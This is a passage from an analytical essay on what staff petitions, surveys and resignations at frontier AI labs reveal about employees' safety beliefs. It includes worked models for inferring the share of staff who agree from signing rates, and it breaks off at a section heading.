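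OpenAI's leaders gave weaker support. The company wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to the work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, but the executives at the top of the list do not include Altman or Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Hassabis had published his own proposal for an AI standards body earlier that month.

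OpenAI's lower signing rate may reflect this cooler support, or its staff may worry less. Jacob Coxon, who has worked for both companies and signed while at Anthropic, thinks they worry less. According to Nolan, he wrote in September that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well. He was resigning in protest at the time, and this is only his opinion of former colleagues. But it fits the difference in signing rates at least as well as pressure does.

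Senior staff are overrepresented on the list, which has two possible explanations. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on well-known people. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and signed the statement, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, asking only senior staff would produce a higher signing rate even without pressure, and their signatures would not be good evidence that junior staff share their fears.

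It is hard to judge how sincere the leaders who signed were, because the statement commits them to nothing. According to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed. This doesn't contradict the statement, since the signers said that no company could be expected to slow down alone. A leader could have gone ahead with the training whether they signed out of conviction or for publicity.

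The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects that premise. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he argued that it is no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, because the danger is now so great and because if one lab stopped, the others could stop more easily. If he is right, staff who signed and kept building more capable models were either less worried than they sounded or mistaken about their own influence. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, though he was less sure than he had been two weeks before. Many signers would answer that their rivals would not stop. That belief is reasonable, but it also suits people who want to keep their jobs, and an outsider can't tell from the list of signers how much that motive influenced them.

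The work people do might be better evidence of their beliefs than the petitions they sign. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that, as far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on aligning AI systems that improve themselves. He thought this would not change unless researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet". Far more people at OpenAI had signed the statement than were doing this work. But researchers don't choose their projects freely, and Shavit was also urging leaders to reassign them.

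### Soft wording and broad support

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the wording hides how bad the situation is. He responded to the opening line, which says a better future "is not guaranteed", by saying that engineers would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was 2% or 90%. He called the phrase "to realize AI's potential" a framing device, because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, so that the public would think of recent hacking incidents while signers thought of human extinction. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

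Like Soares, Mowshowitz was sad that the opening was not stronger. He also conceded that the wording was deliberately ambiguous and preferred Soares's sentence about stopping. But he thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers, and that the organisers had got about as much candour as they could without losing names. Soares took the reference to work already under way on monitoring new models as an attempt to look in control, but Mowshowitz defended it as a way of appealing to the White House.

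Soares and Mowshowitz therefore disagree mainly about whether a petition should convey how worried its signers are or show that many insiders will support a practical step, and hardly at all about what the text means. Soares's version would have drawn fewer signatures, but each would have revealed more about the signer's beliefs. The organisers' version drew many signatures but understates the fears of people like Thomas. He signed happily and thought the text was close to the best that so many people could agree on, but he shared Soares's dislike of the phrase "to realize AI's potential". His pressing motive was to prevent AI from killing a lot of people.

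The comments support Mowshowitz's point about numbers, since it is hard to imagine Moore, Song or Achiam signing a sentence about stopping. They also support Soares's point about candour, because a reader who saw only the statement would not guess that one signer put the chance of catastrophe near 40%. The wish for broad support may not be the only reason for the soft wording. Soares assumed that every company's communications team had fought over the text, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape it. If so, the wording is mild partly because of what employers would accept, and the staff might have signed something stronger.

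### Employees who did not sign

Hardly anyone who refused to sign has publicly explained why. Mowshowitz's two long round-ups of the reactions quote outside critics and many lab employees who signed, but no lab employee explaining why they declined. This is a serious gap, because the great majority of employees at every company did not sign.

Employees may have had several reasons for not signing, and nobody asks people why they didn't sign a letter that most of their colleagues also didn't sign. An Anthropic employee who thinks the idea is foolish would have to contradict the chief executive to say so, and one who thinks the statement is far too weak might not want to damage a cause they support by criticising it. Many must have been too busy to think about it or must never have seen the text. Amazon had a single signer, although 1,235 of its employees had signed the climate group's letter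 on AI eight months earlier, so the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* had probably reached few people there. Mowshowitz found the absence of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, the most conspicuous. SpaceX had dismissed the organisers of a staff letter in 2022, which may have discouraged its employees from signing, but they may equally have disagreed with the statement or never been contacted.

The reluctant signers' comments are the best available guide to why others refused to sign. Someone slightly more suspicious of government than Krisciunas, or slightly more worried than Moore about losing to China, would probably not have signed. Neither would someone who shared Sawyer's view that pacing could do more harm than good but had less faith in advance planning. All of these people could still be very worried about AI, so counting them as unconcerned would be as wrong as counting every signer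 as a supporter of a pause.

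## Anonymous surveys, departures and other signs of what staff think

Most staff at every company did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and the list of signatories can't show what the others think. An anonymous survey could, but nobody appears to have published one of frontier-lab staff that went to every employee or a random sample, used neutrally worded questions, and reported how many people answered. The available evidence is much patchier and consists of surveys of self-selected or loosely defined groups, confidential interviews, and the record of who has quit.

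### Surveys of people who build AI

The most promising survey was designed by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, and Coventry University. It asks staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops people from speaking up, how their employers handle concerns, and which channels they could use. AIWI promises not to rank the companies, so nobody gains by making their employer look better or worse. AIWI plans a report, but the survey has no results yet.

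The design shows why lab staff are hard to survey. AIWI has to confirm that respondents work at a lab without learning who they are, so it plans to ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer and to look for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. On its web page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion. These statements may be compatible, but an engineer afraid of being traced could well decide not to take the survey. People who follow a link from a whistleblower group are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

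*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was a reason for 42%, and fear of losing equity for 40%. The survey also found that 72% would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. At most a tenth of any lab's staff signed a much milder text in July, so if the survey drew on a fair sample of lab staff, n, the share of non-signers who privately agree with a letter, would be very large.

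But "AI workers" can include people at thousands of companies that will never train a frontier model, so the 72% can't be applied to staff at Anthropic or OpenAI. The 82% also covers more than safety, because the agency asked about safety, capability and accuracy concerns together. Someone who kept quiet about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales meeting would count the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model.

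Labs could easily survey their own staff, and some may do so without publishing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, found that only xAI's policy mentioned employee surveys. xAI proposed asking staff to predict future AI capabilities, which would be useful for forecasting but wouldn't necessarily show whether they trust the company.

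### Confidential interviews

Interviewers can't reach as many people as surveys can, but they can ask what someone means. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and promised them anonymity. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

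These interviews took place about ten months before *Pacing the Frontier* expressed the same worry, and they are the closest available equivalent to an anonymous poll taken before a letter circulates. They suggest that the signers' concern was common in private before the letter appeared. The researchers also disagreed about policy, as the signers later did in their comments. They were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One frontier-lab researcher thought verifying that companies kept to such rules would be "a nightmare", and another feared that fixed thresholds would ban useful progress.

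The sample is weak, though. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, and people who accept an invitation to discuss an intelligence explosion probably take the idea seriously. Ten of the participants came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Eleven current and former lab researchers are also far too few to give a percentage for lab staff in general.

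Lab researchers in the study said their leaders encouraged them to discuss these risks. One praised leaders who "talk openly" about the worries and bring them up unprompted. Academics, by contrast, feared ridicule, and one said people who raised such scenarios could look like crackpots. The lab researchers' accounts support Achiam's claim that lab staff could freely discuss AI risk in general. The interviews took place a year before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, so they can't show how free staff feel now.

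Journalists also promise anonymity, and their sources tend to be much more alarmed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who warned that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

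Mills's two dozen sources may be saying what many colleagues think but won't sign, or they may be the most frightened people at the two companies. They equal about 0.15% of the companies' roughly 16,000 LinkedIn profiles. Frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, so the number of sources is almost no guide to how many of their colleagues agree with them. What they describe can still be important, especially if they work directly with the unreleased models.

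### AI researchers in general

Surveys of the wider field reach far more people, but most respondents don't work at a frontier lab. AI Impacts, a research group, found in 2022 that the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when it asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) noted that this was close to the figure Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had cited. In its next survey, of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the typical answer to the first question was again 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics said that effective altruism funding might have influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions.

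Researchers seem much less worried about extinction when nobody asks them about it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers by topic and found that the most common, at 10.6%, was malicious use. Most were concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still mention fraud first, so a company that asks its staff "What worries you about our work?" may find much less fear of catastrophe than one that asks for a probability.

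Lab staff probably worry more about an AI catastrophe than researchers elsewhere do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which covers 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Lab researchers hear arguments about AI safety at work. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the labs, so part of the difference may exist before anyone is hired.

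### The people who left OpenAI

Resigning can be a costly signal of an employee's beliefs, one expensive enough that someone without those beliefs would be unlikely to send it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement clause, he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

OpenAI lost many of its safety staff within a year of the letter that 97% of its employees signed. Sutskever and Leike, the heads of its superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024), who interviewed Kokotajlo for *Exodus at OpenAI*,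 listed eight others who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than anything coordinated.

He is a critic of OpenAI, and his figures would be more informative if compared with turnover on the company's other teams, since researchers change jobs often. He said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record on safety.

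Several people who left OpenAI had signed the letter. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, was one of the earliest to call for Altman's return. He left in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its staff elsewhere. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that she had signed only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to the news site SarkariForms. She said about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there. The Mendocino Voice reported that she left too, because she saw no role that would let her continue the work she wanted to do.

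Campbell, like Sutskever, could sincerely want Altman back and still have serious doubts about OpenAI. Others may have become disillusioned only after signing. At least one signer told Obsolete that they changed their mind as more information came out.

Mowshowitz drew a harsher conclusion from the departure of many non-signers. He argued that if they were being frozen out, many others must have signed to protect themselves, which would make the high signing rate meaningless. But Sutskever, Brundage and Campbell signed and also left, so the departures don't show that refusing to sign ended people's careers at OpenAI.

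A signature count also goes out of date as staff change. By October 2024 OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, up from 770 at the time of the letter. Even if nobody had left, more than half the staff would have joined too late to sign it.

### Later resignations and who can afford them

Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about the technology, and that some were quitting in protest. An Anthropic researcher had just announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry. So many people were leaving xAI that the newsletter joked about how hard it was to keep track. People also leave companies over pay, bosses and boredom, so the xAI departures are weak evidence of staff views on safety unless those leaving gave safety as their reason.

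Jacob Coxon said he left Anthropic that September because Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* less than two months before, but its mild wording gave no hint that he distrusted his employer enough to leave. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* described him as one of a number of AI employees who had loudly quit over safety.

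People who resign publicly are not a random sample of staff, because those with savings or another offer can leave more easily than a new recruit whose visa depends on the job. Well-known researchers also give up little by resigning when rival companies want to hire them, as Leike and Schulman found when both moved to Anthropic. Their moves still reveal something about how they compared the two companies, but much less than Kokotajlo revealed about his views by risking most of his family's wealth.

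Other employees are just as worried but stay because they think they can do more good inside. Kokotajlo had friends who continued to work on AGI safety at OpenAI after the superalignment team had gone. Some departures, like those from Brundage's team, followed a decision by management to end the work. The public learns mainly about people who are willing and legally free to talk. Outsiders can't distinguish someone who accepted a non-disparagement clause in 2023 and left quietly over safety from someone who left for unrelated reasons.

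If the most worried people leave a company, a later survey will find less concern there even if nobody has changed their mind. The people who stay may also become less worried, because, as Kokotajlo told Goldman, the majority at a company shapes which views seem reasonable there. Several people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, which may explain part of the difference in signing rates between the two companies in July 2026.

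### Silence at work

People keep quiet at work even when no one has threatened them. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. About 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as negative or as troublemakers, and so damaging relationships they valued.

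That is almost the same as Movchan Agency's 82%. Keeping quiet at least once therefore seems to be common among employees generally, not just at AI companies. However, the consequences that AI workers feared, such as losing equity or being shut out of the industry, sound worse than a reputation for complaining.

Leaders tend to underestimate this silence because nobody tells them about it. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* covered a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary companies, in which 90% of the executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. A lab's chief executive may likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying that anyone there can speak up.

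Industries where a mistake can kill hundreds of people ask staff directly about safety rather than rely on the chief executive's impression. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects power companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. Plants survey their workers about this, asking, for example, whether they would report a problem and whether they trust the company's process for handling complaints. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. As a condition of restarting the plant, the commission required its owner to have outsiders assess the safety culture there every year for five years.

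A survey can compare groups of staff in a way that a petition can't. In aviation, Reader, Parand and Kirwan (2016) surveyed more than 7,000 pilots for *European pilots' perceptions of safety culture in European aviation*. Pilots were generally positive about safety culture, but those on non-standard contracts and those at low-cost and cargo airlines were less so.

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The panel read thousands of pages of documents, conducted seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews. It reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff had very different impressions of safety at the company, and that employees doubted the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. OpenAI also had a reporting channel, an integrity hotline, when staff signed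 the Right to Warn letter anonymously.

A lab could copy the method by having outsiders ask staff how dangerous they think the company's work is and, separately, whether they would feel safe saying so. The outsiders would repeat the survey at regular intervals, publish the response rate, and compare only departments large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Staff would still have to believe that nobody could trace their answers, which would be hard for people who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs.

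### Asking without exposing anyone

Randomised response, introduced by the economist Stanley Warner in 1965, reduces how much staff have to trust whoever collects their answers. In a common version, each employee reads a question, such as "Is this company moving too fast to be safe?", and privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer yes whatever they think; otherwise, they answer truthfully. Nobody who later reads a yes can tell whether the coin toss required it.

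The company can still work out the total. If t is the share of staff who truly think yes, about half of all staff answer yes because of the coin, and a fraction t of the other half answer yes because they mean it. So

share answering yes = ½ + ½ × t

and therefore

t = 2 × share answering yes − 1

If 62% answer yes, the true share is 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, or 24%.

The coin flip makes the estimate much less precise, because half of the answers carry no information and the formula doubles any error. The table shows how many randomly chosen staff at a large company would have to answer for the estimate to be within three percentage points.

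| Staff who truly think yes | Staff who answer yes with the coin | Answers needed if asked directly | Answers needed with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | about 200 | about 4,260 |
| 24% | 62% | about 780 | about 4,020 |
| 50% | 75% | about 1,070 | about 3,200 |

Small labs could not reach this precision. If all 770 OpenAI employees had answered using the coin method in November 2023, and the true answer had been yes for 24% of them, chance alone would have left the estimate uncertain by about six percentage points either way. That is still precise enough to distinguish a quarter of the staff from half. With 1,000 respondents, the method is about twice as precise as the list experiment, in which staff report only how many statements apply to them.

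The protection isn't complete either. In the example, 24 of every 62 people who answer yes are worried, so a manager who sees a yes should raise their estimate of the chance that its author is worried from 24% to 39%. A no reveals more, because only someone who disagrees and tossed tails can give it. On a safety team where everyone is supposed to be alarmed, this would expose the person who isn't. To fix this, people who toss heads can toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. Both answers are then deniable, and the estimate is about as precise as before.

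The method also depends on people following the coin toss. Some who toss heads will refuse to say yes because it feels like a confession or they suspect a trick. If one in ten people who toss heads refuses, the share of yes answers falls from 62% to 57% and the estimate falls from 24% to 14%. Staff therefore need to understand the method and toss their own coins, since company software that tossed for them could record the results.

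Evidence on whether people cooperate with randomised response is mixed. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared how people in Mississippi said they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion with the official result. Direct questions badly underestimated the votes against the measure, and randomised response came much closer. But *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John and colleagues, 2018) found that the method could produce lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. A lab could check for inaccurate estimates by including a harmless question to which it already knows the answer, such as how many staff joined in the past year.

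Another approach is to reward honest answers, as the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each employee answers the question and also predicts what share of colleagues will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of staff say the company is moving too fast, although everyone predicted 25%. The score for that answer is the logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47, while the opposite answer scores the logarithm of 60/75, or about −0.22. Accurate predictions earn points too. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who is worried will therefore expect worry to be more common than their colleagues predict, so they expect the honest answer to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else answers honestly,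 provided that the group is large and its members start from similar assumptions. Even without rewards, a large gap between predicted and actual worry would reveal pluralistic ignorance to a lab. But paying people according to their answers requires some way to link the answers to the people who gave them, and a small bonus won't persuade an employee who thinks an honest answer could lose them their job.

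## What leaders and boards can infer from a count

Without a private survey, a lab's leaders have to infer what staff think from the signatures on a petition. To do this, they must guess how readily people on each side of a question sign letters about it, and their estimate often depends more on those guesses than on the number of signatures.

### From a signing rate to a share of staff

Let q be the signing rate and t the share of staff who hold the belief in the text (the quantities r and A in the formula for a single letter). Let a be the chance that someone who holds the belief signs, and b the chance that someone who doesn't hold it signs anyway. Then

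q = t × a + (1 − t) × b

and so

t = (q − b) / (a − b)

The shares s and n describe what signers and non-signers privately think, which nobody can see. Leaders and boards can guess a and b more easily because these describe how people behave. Fear, lack of time and not having heard of the letter all lower a, and pressure from colleagues or managers raises b.

At Anthropic, q was 9.8% for *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Trask's figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced. If nobody signed without agreeing, b is zero.

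| Share of believers who signed (a) | Share of staff who agree (t) |
|---|---|
| Half | 20% |
| A fifth | 49% |
| A tenth | 98% |

The same count could therefore come from a staff in which a small minority, half or nearly everyone agrees. A few insincere signatures also lower the estimate. Assuming a fifth of believers signed, the estimated share of staff who agree is 49% when nobody else signed, but 32% when 5% of everyone else did too.

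A very high count has the opposite problem, because people who disagree may also have signed. For the OpenAI letter of 2023, q was 97%. If every believer and 95% of the others signed, only 40% of staff agreed. If 90% of the others signed, 70% agreed, and if half of them did, 94% agreed. The closer a and b are, the more a small error in either guess changes the estimate. When they are equal, the signing rate is the same whatever staff believe. Even if the guesses of 100% and 95% were right, chance alone would leave the 40% estimate uncertain by about 24 points either way.

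Working backwards from a possible conclusion is often more useful. If most of OpenAI's staff disagreed with the letter, more than 94% of those who disagreed must have signed it anyway. That rate would be extraordinarily high, even with so much money at stake.

### What copying does to the formula

The formula treats a and b as fixed, as if each employee decided alone. If a fifth of Anthropic's believers signed, each deciding separately, chance would move the estimate of 49% by only about four points. If teams of ten each signed together or not at all, there would be a tenth as many separate decisions, and the margin would grow to about 12 points.

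Copying also makes a depend on how many others are expected to sign. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) gives an example with ten people who would all gain from the fall of a regime, which happens only if at least three of them revolt. Each knows their own cost of taking part, which could be anything from nothing to the full value of the change. If everyone correctly anticipates what the others will do, the chance that each person takes part can be 0%, 3.6% or 28%. Everyone wants the change in all three cases, so t is 100%, but a can be zero or more than a quarter. Two labs with identical staff could likewise produce very different counts because employees at one of them expected more colleagues to sign.

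### When numbers carry information

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1993), also studies the problem from the leader's side. In the model, each member of the public knows something about whether a policy is bad, but the leader sees only how many of them protest. Some extremists protest whatever they know, to manipulate the leader. Other extremists stay at home and hope that the leader decides in ignorance. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins don't find protesting worth the effort. The remaining people, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, protest only if what they know suggests the policy is bad. A rational leader subtracts the extremists who would have protested anyway, and changes course if the estimated number of activist moderates passes a critical level.

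By this reasoning, a board learns little when a researcher who has thought for ten years that AI will probably kill everyone signs, because they would have signed in any month. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whose comment Mowshowitz quoted, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. A board learns more about what has happened inside the lab when someone whose mind has changed signs. Leaders should also compare a count with the one they would have expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had already put probabilities on several possible futures, and he became more hopeful largely because the letter had appeared and drawn such support.

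Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, applied her theory to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November 1989, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. In her account, the growing crowds made public some of what people had known privately about the regime, and the regime could not survive it. The demonstrations then dwindled as there was less left to reveal. *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action* replaces the single leader with an electorate, whose members see how many people act before an election and vote for change if the number is high enough. The count on a staff letter likewise reaches colleagues and governments as well as the board.

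The economist Marco Battaglini was more pessimistic. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, proved that if each person's information is too poor, a leader can learn nothing from a protest of any size. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, set out a simpler version, which translates easily to a lab. A problem is equally likely to be real or not, and each employee has a private clue that is correct with probability p. Let L be how bad the leader thinks it would be to ignore a real problem, divided by how bad it would be to act on a false alarm. Let W be the same ratio for the staff, who worry more about ignoring a real problem. Signing is free. No information reaches the leader if

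L < W × ((1 − p) / p)²

An employee with a reassuring clue knows that their signature matters only if the count is just short of what it takes to persuade the leader. A reluctant leader takes many signatures to persuade, so a count that close means many colleagues must have had worrying clues. The employee concludes that the problem is probably real and signs despite their own clue. Others with reassuring clues reason the same way, so a and b become equal, and the leader, knowing this, ignores the count. If L is high enough, staff follow their own clues, and the leader's chance of a mistake approaches zero as the number of staff grows.

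Battaglini and colleagues tested this on 177 people at New York University and 721 online. Each "citizen" drew a ball from a jar that held either 60 gold balls and 40 silver or the reverse. The citizen could then send a "policy maker" a message against choosing silver, the policy maker's safer bet. The payments created either a mild or a sharp conflict of interest. In the sharp version, L was 0.3 and W was about 6.7, so by the formula the messages should have carried no information unless each clue was right more than about 82% of the time. The clues in the experiment were right 60% of the time.

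| | Mild conflict | Sharp conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the message after drawing gold (a) | 75% to 92% | 82% to 89% |
| Sent the message after drawing silver (b) | 12% to 15% | 35% to 40% |

People were more honest than the theory predicts. Even in the sharp conflict, citizens who had drawn gold sent the message much more often than those who hadn't. But the rate among those who hadn't drawn gold more than doubled. If 25 citizens in a group of 50 had sent the message, a policy maker using the rates from the mild-conflict game of that size (75% of those with gold and 14% of the others) would estimate that 59% of the group had drawn gold. With the rates from the sharp-conflict game (82% and 38%), the estimate would be 27%. A board known to be very reluctant to slow down should therefore expect more signatures from people who aren't sure that anything is wrong.

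In other games, citizens saw the draws of everyone in their group of five before deciding, and their messages became more informative. Teams that discuss a letter before signing may likewise sign for better reasons. But each team then acts more like one well-informed person than several separate people, so the board should count teams instead of individual signers.

When staff fear their employer, the least realistic assumption is that signing carries no personal burden. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) adds a burden of taking part, which differs from person to person, and a random number of activists who turn out regardless. Its formula for expected turnout has the same form as the formula for q. When the leader is hard to persuade, the burden can make protest more credible, because people with worrying information are more willing to bear it.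 A letter that staff are afraid to sign can therefore carry more information than one they can sign without fear, even though it attracts fewer names. Very strong feelings can undo this, since people who care enough will sign whatever they know.

Ekmekci and Lauermann measure how much a leader can learn from turnout by taking the difference between the turnout expected if the problem is real and the turnout expected if it isn't, then dividing it by the random variation in turnout. Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that something has gone badly wrong at its lab, and expects 10% of staff to sign a letter if it has and 5% if it hasn't. If unrelated matters, such as the organisers' energy or a holiday week, typically move the signing rate by five points, a rate of 9.8% should raise the board's estimate from 20% to only about 28%. If they typically move it by two points, the same rate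 should raise the estimate to about 82%. A lab that has seen only one or two petitions has no good way to know whether two points or five is closer to the truth.

### Belief, conduct and truth

A board might want to know what staff believe, what they will do, or whether they are right. The formula helps only with belief.

OpenAI's directors in November 2023 most urgently needed to know how many people would really leave for Microsoft. Sincerity is a poor guide to that. An employee who disagreed with the letter but signed because colleagues did might well have left because they did too, while one who meant every word might have stayed for the shares. To predict what signers will do, a board should look at what they would give up by leaving and whether they have somewhere to go. It should also look at who they are, because a lab can lose a tenth of its sales staff and carry on, but might not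 survive losing the few dozen people who run its largest training jobs. Finally, it should consider how much it would lose by guessing wrong. If half the staff leaving would destroy the company, a one in five chance of that is serious even if most signers are bluffing.

How strongly a count suggests that staff are right depends on what they know and how independently they learned it. Five hundred people who have read the same internal report amount to one source. The list that akrolsmir copied, *Pacing the Frontier*, includes OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and its technical lead for pretraining data, as well as people who sell Anthropic's products. On whether AI is speeding up AI research, ten signatures from people who train models should move a board more than a hundred from people who don't. On whether an international agreement would work, neither group has any special knowledge. A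 large count is a good reason to investigate a problem, but it doesn't replace an investigation. The board can ask signers for their evidence and have somebody check it.

### Narrowing the guesses

A board can't observe a and b, but it can rule out many of their possible values. It should first decide exactly which belief it is asking about. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was striking to see so many staff from different companies agree "on this point", meaning that the world needs tools for pacing AI. For that belief, b was probably close to zero. For the belief that companies should slow down now, b must have been much higher, since about three times as many commenters wanted only the option to slow down as wanted to use it. Clear wording helps in other settings too. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the US Congress,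 found that protests with focused messages are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones.

Leaders and boards next need to know how many people saw the letter. If only half of Anthropic's staff knew about *Pacing the Frontier* before the count, the signing rate among those who did was 19.6%, and every estimate based on their chance of signing should double. Organisers can report how many people they contacted. Management shouldn't search its own message logs to find out who saw the letter, because staff who learned of that would be more afraid to open the next one.

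Organisers can also share how many people signed each hour, without giving names. Signatures added before the list was visible are the closest to independent decisions. A surge soon after a well-known manager signs suggests copying or pressure, although the manager may only have posted the link.

The share of anonymous signers can indicate whether staff are afraid, and of whom. When many hide their names from a hostile management, other believers are probably not signing at all, so a is low and support is wider than the count suggests. If almost everyone signs openly and management wants the letter to succeed, b may be high. It also matters who organised and wrote the letter. Axios reported that OpenAI helped with the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, which may have attracted people who wanted to please the company as well as believers.

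Boards can also learn from the people who didn't sign. Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995) lets people act for a change, act against it or abstain, and the policymaker learns from abstentions as well as actions. A board could compare signing rates across departments that all received the letter, combining small ones so that nobody can work out who declined. If the team closest to the alleged problem signed less than the rest, the board should find out whether its members are less worried about the problem or more afraid to sign. But the board shouldn't assume that staff agree with a petition because nobody started a rival one. Ekmekci and Lauermann found that when people could join protests on either side, often only one side would attract participants, because people stop joining a protest that they know the leader takes less seriously.

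A private survey after the letter can directly measure a and b, the signing rates among staff who agree with the text and staff who don't, by asking people what they think and whether they signed. Suppose that 45% of Anthropic's staff agreed with the text, and that 20% of those who agreed and 1.5% of those who didn't said they had signed. The overall signing rate would then be 9.8%, which matches the actual one. If the two were far apart, the board would know that some people had misreported or that the respondents didn't represent the staff. The board could also use a and b as a starting point for interpreting the next letter, though both would change if the text or the risk of signing did.

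Surveys have their own weaknesses. Lohmann criticised researchers who had surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990 about why they had protested a year earlier. The protests had succeeded by then, and she doubted that people would have given the same answers if the protests had failed. She also noted that answers vary with the wording and order of questions, and that respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, whereas protesters give something up to take part. A board should therefore survey staff before it is clear whether a letter has worked. If staff are still frightened at that point, the board can ask again a month or two later and compare the results.

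For Anthropic, these checks leave a wide range. Signing carried little risk there, so the share of believers who signed was probably higher than it would be for a letter that management disliked, but many people never sign anything or hadn't seen the text. If between 15% and 40% of believers signed, and at most 1% of everyone else did, then between 23% and 65% of staff agreed that the world needs tools for pacing AI. The 15% and 40% limits are guesses. A board using them could reject the idea that only a handful of people share the worry, but it couldn't tell whether a majority did.

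### "It was only a cascade"

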